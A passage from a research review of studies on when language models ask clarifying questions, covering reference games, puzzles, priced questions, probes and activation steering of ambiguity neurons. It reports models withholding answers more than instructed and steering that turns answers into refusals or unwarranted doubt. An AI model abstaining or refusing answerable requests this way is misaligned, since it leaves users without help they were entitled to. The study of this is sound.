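All three can mix uncertainty about the request with other kinds of uncertainty. For example, a model's answers may vary because it lacks a fact or can't read an image. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has an agent state two numbers, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how much the request leaves open. When the second number reaches a fixed level, the software asks the user. Because this rule triggers the questions, the method tests how good the estimates are, not whether a model would ask by itself.

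Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that a request is complete. A model that ranks by revenue in all five runs has an entropy of zero even if the user meant profit. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem and have another model check each request for missing information.

### A game with three coloured grids

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a guessing game. The player sees three grids of nine coloured squares and must pick the one that a person described, for example as "Bottom left is bright pink." The grids and descriptions came from games between people, who picked correctly 92% of the time. Rounds were harder when the other two grids had colours similar to the target's.

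In the baseline run, each model had to pick a grid five times per round. The majority choice counted as its answer, and the share of picks that matched it counted as its confidence. In the clarification run, the model responded once per round and was told to pick a grid if it could clearly identify one and otherwise to ask a question. For each round in which a model asked a question, the researchers could check how accurate and consistent it had been when it couldn't ask.

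The table gives percentages for GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same sample of 481 rounds, and for Qwen on the full set of about 11,800.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 72B, sample | Qwen 72B, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked on easy rounds | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Asked on medium rounds | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Asked on hard rounds | 17 | 24 | 23 |
| Baseline accuracy, all rounds | 91 | 77 | 71 |
| Baseline accuracy, rounds it asked about | 71 | 78 | 63 |
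| Agreement among five answers, all rounds | 99 | 91 | 92 |
| Agreement, rounds it asked about | 96 | 87 | 87 |

GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of rounds, and it tended to get those rounds wrong. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among the hard rounds alone, its baseline accuracy was 58% on those where it asked and 87% across all of them.

If we assume that a round needed a question when the baseline answer was wrong, GPT-5-mini asked on about 42% of the rounds that needed one and 10% of the others. That gives a *d*′, which measures how well asking distinguished the two kinds of round, of about 1.1. Qwen 72B's *d*′ was about zero on the sample and 0.3 on the full set.

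Qwen's questions were weakly linked to its uncertainty, so Ali and colleagues' conclusion that the two were largely decoupled is a little too strong. On the full set, Qwen asked more about rounds it got wrong, and with roughly 2,800 questions the difference isn't due to chance. In the sample where the researchers checked Qwen's answer probabilities, its preferred grid had an average probability of 77% on rounds it asked about and 84% overall. Still, Qwen asked at practically the same rate whether a round was easy or hard. The two models differ in what leads them to ask, as well as in how often they ask.

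The questions were often poor. One of the researchers judged only 42% of Qwen's 116 questions in the sample to be relevant to the task. After the description "Middle square is dark purple", for instance, Qwen asked which grid the speaker meant, a question that would fit any round of the game. The researcher answered the relevant questions and responded to the others with a clearer description. Qwen's accuracy on these rounds fell from 78% to 74%, a net loss of four rounds, which could easily be chance.

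Clearer descriptions didn't help, which is odd, but Qwen may have had trouble reading the grids rather than understanding the speaker. If so, its questions could reflect real uncertainty that the speaker's answers wouldn't remove. GPT-5-mini timed its questions better, but the researchers didn't answer them, so they may not have been more useful.

The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B asked on only 0.2% of all rounds, although it picked the right grid just 52% of the time.

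The evidence for GPT-5-mini concerns its errors more than its measured uncertainty. On rounds where it asked, its five answers agreed 96% of the time, but it was wrong on 29% of those rounds. Five answers are a coarse measure of uncertainty, because a model with a 90% chance of picking a particular grid will still give five identical answers, and so look certain, 59% of the time. A model can also misread a grid in the same way every time. GPT-5-mini may have been uncertain in ways that repeated answers don't reveal, or it may have asked in response to a surface cue that makes descriptions hard to apply, such as an unusual colour word.

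### A puzzle with 24 pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a task in which a person sees a target pattern of four pieces, while the model sees the 24 available pieces, many of them alike. The person tells the model which piece to place and where. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 turns from recorded games, along with the preceding conversation. In one call, the model placed a piece or replied. In a separate call, it stated a probability for each of the 24 pieces.

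The table gives the results when the models saw images of the pieces, apart from the second row, where they saw written descriptions.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a clarifying question, images (%) | 3.5 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| Turns with a clarifying question, text (%) | 1.6 | 23.8 | 8.8 |
| Entropy of stated belief when it placed a piece | 1.58 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of stated belief when it placed none | 1.87 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
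| AUROC for predicting its own errors | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

All three models had more spread-out beliefs on turns where they didn't place a piece. For GPT-5, the entropy was equivalent to 2.7 equally likely pieces on those turns, compared with 1.6 when it placed one. But the models didn't always ask a question when they placed nothing. GPT-4.1 placed nothing on roughly 10% to 15% of turns and asked on only 3.5%, so its result mostly reflects other kinds of reply. GPT-5 kept to questions on most of the turns where it placed nothing, so its result is better evidence that asking rises with stated uncertainty.

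The pattern reverses across models. GPT-4.1 had the most spread-out beliefs but asked the least. It may have a much higher threshold for asking than GPT-5, or the two may just differ in how they put uncertainty into numbers.

The last row of the table shows how well these beliefs predicted mistakes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong placement has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.55, so its beliefs barely predicted its mistakes. A rule that flagged its placements with above-median entropy would catch 57% of the wrong ones but also flag 46% of the correct ones.

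A model could therefore ask exactly when its stated belief is spread over several possibilities and still judge poorly when to ask. A lower threshold for asking would catch more errors but also produce more unneeded questions. Only a better estimate of uncertainty would reduce both missed errors and unneeded questions.

Poelitz and colleagues also tested how such a signal affects people by showing 210 participants recorded turns and asking how they would respond to the model's placements. With the model's ordinary messages, participants accepted 79% of correct placements and 78% of wrong ones. When the messages added a precise description of the piece, and expressed doubt on about half of the wrong turns, participants accepted 74% and 36%. When the researchers instead used GPT-4.1's own entropy to choose which turns expressed doubt, participants accepted 60% of correct placements and 50%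 of wrong ones. These turns came from the first two puzzles of each game, where GPT-4.1's beliefs predicted its errors no better than chance, so the signal might work somewhat better elsewhere.

### Vague words and similar pieces

In one of two tests that varied the difficulty, the same researchers rewrote the person's instruction in steps, from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." With each vaguer version, entropy rose by 0.31 to 0.51, and the share of turns on which the model placed a piece fell by 9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by more than 20 for the two newer models.

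The other test kept the instruction the same but replaced some of the available pieces with ones that looked like the target. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, about as much as with vaguer instructions. But entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19, and the models generally placed pieces as often as before. Their stated belief usually didn't spread over the similar pieces. On 38% of turns with images, its peak moved to a different piece, typically one of the look-alikes, and stayed almost as high.

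The contrast between the two tests weakens the case for anchoring. Stated beliefs and non-placements both responded strongly to the wording and weakly to the pieces, so vague wording might be a surface cue that affects each separately. They would then be correlated even if the belief did not influence whether the model asks.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) identifies a further problem with using stated confidence as a measure. Models answered factual questions and rated their confidence before learning that they could withhold the answer. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, the ratings were better at predicting whether a model would withhold its answer than whether the answer was right. The typical difference in AUROC between the two predictions was 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for answer probabilities.

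A low rating may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to commit. If this reluctance also affects beliefs about puzzle pieces, it would partly explain why those beliefs are related to not placing a piece. A distribution over 24 pieces is less open to this effect than a single rating, but the puzzle study can't rule it out.

### Certainty ratings and priced questions

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a building game in which two speakers leave out the same kinds of detail, but guessing is riskier with one than with the other. A typical instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then a yellow stack, without giving the yellow stack's height. The natural guess is three. This kind of guess is always right with the speaker called Pia, but wrong for 8 of the 12 underspecified instructions from the other speaker, Lisa. The model sees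 the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn how the speakers differ.

In one set of runs, models rated their certainty from 1 to 4. In another, they gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one, and they could give up 5 points to ask one question per structure. A wrong guess is therefore 20 points worse than a right one, and the threshold *c*/*L* is 5/20, or 0.25. Guessing earns 10 points with Pia and loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking earns 5 with either. A model that has learned how reliable each speaker is should always ask Lisa and never ask Pia.

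| | Fall in certainty with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.50 | 9.50 |

The question counts are averages per 20 instructions, of which 12 were underspecified. Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detect Lisa's unreliability but don't act on it. GPT-5.1 fits that description best because its ratings fell the most and it asked her no questions.

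However, a badly placed threshold could give the same results. GPT-5.1 might have been less sure with Lisa, but not unsure enough to give up 5 points to ask. Gemini asked about almost every underspecified instruction from Pia, so it had little room to ask Lisa more often. Only Claude asked at a middling rate, where a change would show, but its ratings hardly differed between the speakers.

In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked on almost every underspecified instruction. Trying several penalties between 0 and 5 points per question might show whether GPT-5.1 asks Lisa more often than Pia at any of them. Gemini would need penalties above 5 points.

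Gemini's result also shows a limit of comparing how often a model asks questions about clear and underspecified requests. Nearly all its questions concerned underspecified instructions, so by that measure it was excellent at telling the two apart. But it lost 5 points by asking Pia about details it could have inferred correctly every time.

### Varying uncertainty and instructions separately

The most direct test of anchoring would vary the model's uncertainty and its instructions independently, on the same requests. Suppose every request is "List top customers", and the model also receives a short note from the company's files. In the clear version, the note defines "top" as highest revenue. In the intermediate version, it mentions that most teams mean revenue. In the unclear version, it defines an unrelated term. The notes have the same length and style, so the model can't use either to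 tell the versions apart.

Each version then appears with four system prompts: a neutral one, a paraphrase of it, one that says the user is busy, and one that says mistakes are expensive. With 100 requests and ten runs of each combination, the experiment takes 12,000 runs, fewer than AM-Bench used.

The researcher first forbids questions and checks that the notes change the spread of interpretations but the prompts don't. The researcher then gives the model the same combinations of notes and prompts with questions allowed. The rates below are invented.

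| Asking rate (%) | Clear | Intermediate | Unclear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Busy user, threshold moved | 1 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Busy user, questions at random | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Busy user, override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prompt about the busy user only moves the model's threshold for asking, it cuts the odds of asking by about the same factor at each level of uncertainty, here to one-ninth. The second and third rows have the same average, so the overall asking rate doesn't distinguish them. A model whose questions never depended on uncertainty would have a flat row under the neutral prompt too. The paraphrase should not change the asking rate at any level of uncertainty.

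The researcher should also count irrelevant questions separately. In an experiment on how people respond to requests, Tsvilodub and colleagues had participants rate both a clarifying question and an irrelevant one, "Why should I do that?" Uncertainty raised ratings for the clarifying question far more than for the irrelevant one, so it didn't just make people more inclined to ask something. A model would fail this check if an unhelpful note made it ask more questions of every kind.

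No known 2026 study has run this experiment on clarifying questions. Bila and colleagues varied the risk of guessing but used only one penalty for asking in their main test. Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar experiment on factual uncertainty, telling GPT-4o to withhold answers below a stated level of confidence. Each extra percentage point of confidence offset 1.8 points of the instructed level, so the model gave its own confidence more weight than the instruction called for. It was also too cautious, withholding about half its answers at 80% confidence when told to answer above 46%. But in this part of the study, the researchers measured the model's confidence and didn't set it.

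Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and withholding an answer earned nothing, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 91% for a penalty of 10. Models almost never withheld answers, even with penalties of up to 100. On a set of very hard exam questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% under penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

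Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence, while Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the studies also used different models and questions. A crossed experiment on clarification should therefore include both a stated penalty for asking and a stated level of doubt at which to ask. If it included only the penalty, a model that didn't convert the penalty into a threshold would appear unable to adjust its threshold at all.

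## Evidence from inside the network

Stated confidence and repeated answers are part of a model's output, so whatever distorts its decision to ask could distort them too. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the numbers the network computes while it reads a request. If they can use those numbers to tell unclear requests from clear ones even when the model asks nothing, the model may have detected that the request was unclear but had a high threshold for asking.

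### Reading and changing a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that later layers use. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In the studies below, a neuron is one position in this list.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. The researcher runs the model on requests labelled ambiguous or clear and records a hidden state *z* for each one. The probe then computes

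P(ambiguous) = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*),

where *w*·*z* multiplies each number in *z* by its own weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the DPO loss, which here gives a probability. With just two neurons, if *z* is (0.5, 2), *w* is (1, 2) and *b* is −3, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts *w* and *b* but leaves the language model alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new requests.

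A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three image models to say in one word whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Probes could also recover the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly, although these were irrelevant to the answer. A model could likewise encode a request's ambiguity without this affecting whether it asks for clarification.

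Activation steering tests for an effect. The researcher chooses a direction *v*, with one number per neuron, and adds it to the hidden state while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then process the altered state as usual. One common choice for *v* is the average hidden state on ambiguous requests minus the average on clear ones. If the push makes the model ask more, then something in *v* can affect asking. It may still not be what normally drives asking, because a large push can create hidden states that no real request would produce.

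### One to three neurons

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all small models from 2024. They paired ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA and SituatedQA datasets with clarified versions. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the layer 14 hidden states across all tokens, trained each probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each.

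The probes classified 90.7% to 97.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% to 62% for four existing methods that relied on the same models' output.

The researchers then ranked the neurons by their weight in the probe and added random noise to the top few until the probe failed. This took one neuron each in Mistral and Gemma and three in Llama, and the neurons were the same for both datasets. New probes that used only these "ambiguity-encoding neurons" were still 88.6% to 96.9% accurate.

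The steering experiments used 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that each model had answered directly, and another 500 on which it had abstained. The table shows how often steering changed the behaviour.

| Replies changed (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to abstention, 1–3 neurons, AmbigQA | 18.0 | 52.0 | 13.2 |
| Answer to abstention, 1–3 neurons, SituatedQA | 23.8 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
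| Answer to abstention, all neurons, AmbigQA | 68.8 | 62.8 | 53.6 |
| Answer to abstention, all neurons, SituatedQA | 73.6 | 93.2 | 56.8 |
| Abstention to answer, 1–3 neurons, AmbigQA | 20.2 | 56.2 | 18.4 |
| Abstention to answer, 1–3 neurons, SituatedQA | 22.6 | 52.6 | 16.6 |

Changing three numbers out of 4,096 can flip half of Llama's replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models represent ambiguity compactly and that this representation controls whether they answer, but both claims are open to doubt.

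### What the probes may have read

The clarified questions are usually longer and more specific than the originals. In AmbigQA, the originals are real Google searches, while annotators wrote the clarified versions. One ambiguous question in the paper has "iraq" in lowercase, which an annotator might well have corrected. A probe could pick up on length, capital letters or the presence of a year, and the paper reports no test of how well these cues alone tell the two versions apart.

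Averaging over tokens makes text length a particular concern. Many language models have a few neurons with an enormous value on the first token of any text and small values elsewhere. Interpretability researchers call these massive activations, and neuron 2070 in Mistral 7B, the one this study singled out, is a well-known example. If such a neuron has a value of 400 on the first token and zero on the rest, its average is 40 over ten tokens and 25 over sixteen, so the average depends only on the length of the text. Length probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, because some ambiguous questions are long and some clear ones are short. A classifier trained only on the number of tokens would show how much length explains.

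The signal also appears suspiciously early. The probes reached full accuracy before layer 5, and in Gemma the single neuron passed 90% by layer 2. Recognising that "the All-Star game" could mean several sports takes some knowledge of the world, which one might expect to appear in later layers. For comparison, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether probes could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Those probes stayed close to chance through layer 4 and levelled off only around layer 16.

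Zhang and colleagues ran two checks. Their probes worked when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and the probes classified as clear 89% to 99% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly unambiguous trivia questions. Neither check rules out that the probes rely on surface cues such as length, because clarifying a question adds words in both datasets, and trivia questions also tend to be long and specific.

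Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, show that transfer between datasets can be weak evidence about a model's hidden states. They trained a classifier on word counts alone to recognise questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on a second dataset of such questions, where 0.5 is guessing.

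AmbigQA itself offers a better control, because the original searches that annotators judged clear have the same source and style as the ambiguous ones. If a probe separated those two groups, its success would be much harder to explain by length or capital letters.

Another option is to write requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different property, namely whether a request needs outside information, a calculation or an action. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a live lookup, but the request already contains the answer. On 220 requests like this, probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. A similar test for ambiguity would include long questions that mention a year but are still ambiguous,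 and short questions that are unambiguous.

### What the steering moved

The steering experiments measured abstention, and the judge counted both refusals and clarifying questions as abstentions. Gemma named the prime minister of Iraq before steering, but afterwards replied that it had no access to real-time information. Llama named the most-viewed video on YouTube before steering, but afterwards replied that it couldn't search for a specific video. None of the paper's three example replies after steering asks the user a question, so the results provide little evidence about clarification in particular.

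A second problem is that the researchers found the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions. These groups differ in behaviour as well as ambiguity, so the direction could partly represent a readiness to refuse. It could also reflect the suffix they added to each question to reinforce the style of reply they wanted. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions, all of which the model had answered directly, would have removed the difference in behaviour.

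The paper's most important gap is that it doesn't report how steering changes the model's responses to clear questions. The researchers meant to steer only when the probe flagged a question as ambiguous, so they tested the probe on clear questions but not the steering. If steering makes the model refuse clear questions just as often as ambiguous ones, the neurons affect its general willingness to answer, not its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

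The paper also doesn't report steering randomly chosen neurons. Changing a neuron with an enormous value might disrupt the model broadly and make it stop answering for no good reason. But disruption alone doesn't explain the results well, because the direction of the push mattered. Pushing towards abstention left 93% to 99% of existing abstentions in place, while pushing the opposite way turned many of them into answers.

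### Ambiguity directions and confidence

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, measured the effect of steering on clear text. They sorted pairs of ambiguous and clarified sentences by type of ambiguity and used the average difference between the hidden states in each pair as the steering direction. They tested seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

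They asked each model whether a sentence was ambiguous and computed

ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

They then pushed the hidden state towards ambiguity and away from it, and recorded the difference in ψ between the two pushes. Selectivity is the average difference for ambiguous sentences minus the average for clear ones. A push that made "Yes" more likely by the same amount for every sentence would have a selectivity of zero. They found positive selectivity in the lower-middle layers, though they call the steering effect weak.

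This is better evidence than the abstention results that steering can affect more than a general bias. However, the researchers chose the layer with the highest selectivity, which makes the result look stronger. They also prompted the models to judge ambiguity, so the models may not behave the same way when they are only answering questions. In one example, a multiple-choice question asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. After being steered towards ambiguity, the model wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. The word "current" already settles which person is meant, so steering can also create unwarranted doubt.

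The researchers mainly wanted to make models' confidence match how often they are right. Their method, DART, fine-tunes a model while penalising changes to its hidden states that fall outside the ambiguity directions. The table shows the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA.

| Version | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering towards ambiguity | 0.458 |
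| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieves 92% of the total improvement. The ambiguity directions work better than random ones, so they probably contain something relevant to confidence. But Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the directions represent ambiguity itself, and they didn't compare these directions with ones for difficulty or general uncertainty. They also didn't measure whether the models asked more or better clarifying questions.

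### Whether hidden states hold more than the output

When a probe does better than a model's replies, the model may contain information that it doesn't express, similar to the "knowing but not showing" that Su and Cardie inferred from replies alone. Villuri and colleagues looked for the point at which this information is lost. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions to a set of logic problems. Half were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. When asked whether each conclusion followed, the model answered "yes" every time.

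A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this information also reached the output. Just before answering, the model scores every possible next word, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" separated the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. This difference was larger for valid conclusions, but it favoured "yes" for all conclusions, valid and invalid. On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change to "no".

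Subtracting one constant from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 82%. The examples moved the average almost exactly to the point where the answer changes, and mostly preserved the model's ranking of the conclusions (a correlation of 0.79). With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was barely better than the output scores (0.989 against 0.980).

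The equivalent check for clarification, suggested earlier for base models, is to compare the probability of a clarifying question after clear and unclear requests. If it were 0.1% after clear requests and 2% after unclear ones, the model would almost never ask, but the distinction between them would still affect its output probabilities.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states contain much more information than the output uses. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they computed the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They used this direction to choose answers to new multiple-choice questions. This method beat choosing the most probable answer by 10 to 32 percentage points on science questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, where confident answers are often wrong.

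That comparison favours the hidden states, because the researchers used labelled examples to find the direction but not to adjust the output probabilities. A simple correction to the probabilities, fitted to the same 50 questions, might close part of the gap. On TruthfulQA, the direction may also reflect wording, if the right answers are phrased more cautiously than the wrong ones. When the researchers used a direction from the science questions to choose among five answers that a model had written itself, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. They attribute this result to the different format of the answers.

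Villuri and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues disagree about how much of the information in a model's hidden states its output leaves unused, but they measure the output differently. The first study compares two words in a fixed format, and the second compares the probabilities of whole answers. The first is the better guide here because it controls more carefully for wording. It also found that, for ordinary written answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text matched or beat the probes. Neither study conflicts with Nikas and colleagues, who tested whether a direction affects judgments and confidence, not whether hidden states are more informative than the output.

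### Missing information in newer models

The best-controlled evidence that models encode missing information comes from Kamiński and colleagues, who tested six open models, including Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. One of their datasets contains pairs of nearly identical mathematics problems, where one problem in each pair lacks something needed to solve it. Word count failed to identify the incomplete problems in this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.24. Probes trained on this dataset and tested on another set of mathematics problems, or the reverse, reached 0.77 to 0.97. These models therefore seem to encode whether a quantity is missing in mathematics problems, and not just the style of the question.

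The results were much weaker for conversations in which a user revealed one requirement per turn. Probes trained on single problems mostly performed at or below chance in the middle and late layers of three of the four models. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but so did a classifier that counted words in the user's messages.

The researchers also had their software tell the model to ask a clarifying question whenever a conversation probe flagged a turn as lacking information. The flags were right 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for random flags, but the added questions didn't reliably increase the number of tasks the models completed. Using the true labels in place of the probe would have helped only a little, so most of the remaining problem was in how the models used the answers.

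Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, found a similar gap in mathematics. A probe trained on a model's hidden states before and after it wrote a question could predict whether its final solution would be right. But letting the model ask and get an answer was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

### Changing the prompt while probing

None of these studies shows what happens inside a model when an instruction changes how often it asks clarifying questions. A direct test would add a probe to the experiment proposed in the previous section and run it under both the neutral prompt and the busy-user prompt. If the model asks less often under the busy-user prompt but the probe separates the requests equally well under both, the prompt has probably changed how the signal read by the probe affects the model's behavior, not the signal itself.

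No known study has done this for clarifying questions. The closest is *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which tested three older models on questions about a passage that might not contain the answer. On one dataset, adding a hint to the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-T5's F1 score for recognising such questions from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model catches with the share of its abstentions that are correct. The hint also lowered scores on answerable questions by an average of about 8%.

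Probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with or without the hint. The information was available even when the models hardly ever acted on it, which fits a moved threshold or an overridden link better than an absence of knowledge. But Slobodkin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, and each probe may have found a different signal. The results therefore don't show that the same signal was present with and without the hint, or that it was equally strong.

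A better version would train the probe under the neutral prompt and then leave it unchanged. It should read the last token before the reply, because a token's hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. An instruction that comes after the request can't change the hidden states of the request's tokens, so a probe that reads those tokens would give the same output whatever the instruction did.

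The new prompt may also shift the probe's output by the same amount for every request, so it is better to compare how well the probe separates clear from unclear requests than to compare its average output. If the separation disappears, a new probe trained under the new prompt can show whether the information is gone or is now encoded in a different direction.

A probe trained on annotators' judgments of ambiguity detects what people find ambiguous. To detect the model's own uncertainty, the probe would have to predict how much the model's interpretations vary when the model isn't allowed to ask for clarification, and do so among requests of similar length and style.

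Even a stable signal might be unrelated to whether the model asks, so the test also needs steering. Suppose steering towards ambiguity adds 2 to the log-odds of a clarifying question under the neutral prompt. The invented figures below show what the same steering would do under the busy-user prompt.

| Asking rate on an unclear request (%) | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 88 | 98 |
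| Busy user, threshold moved | 12 | 50 |
| Busy user, link overridden | 12 | 12 |

If the instruction moved only the threshold, the push still adds 2 to the log-odds of asking, and the asking rate rises from 12% to 50%. If the instruction stopped the signal from affecting whether the model asks, the push has no effect. If the push has no effect under the neutral prompt either, that signal wasn't causing the model's questions, though another one might have been.

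The researcher should apply the same push to clear requests, and a push of the same size in random directions to both clear and unclear requests. The judge should count only questions about missing information, not refusals. To test several wordings of each prompt, the researcher could use Gupta and Tanwisuth's set, which is partly suitable. It has 72 system prompts, including three versions of every instruction, and a baseline with no system prompt.
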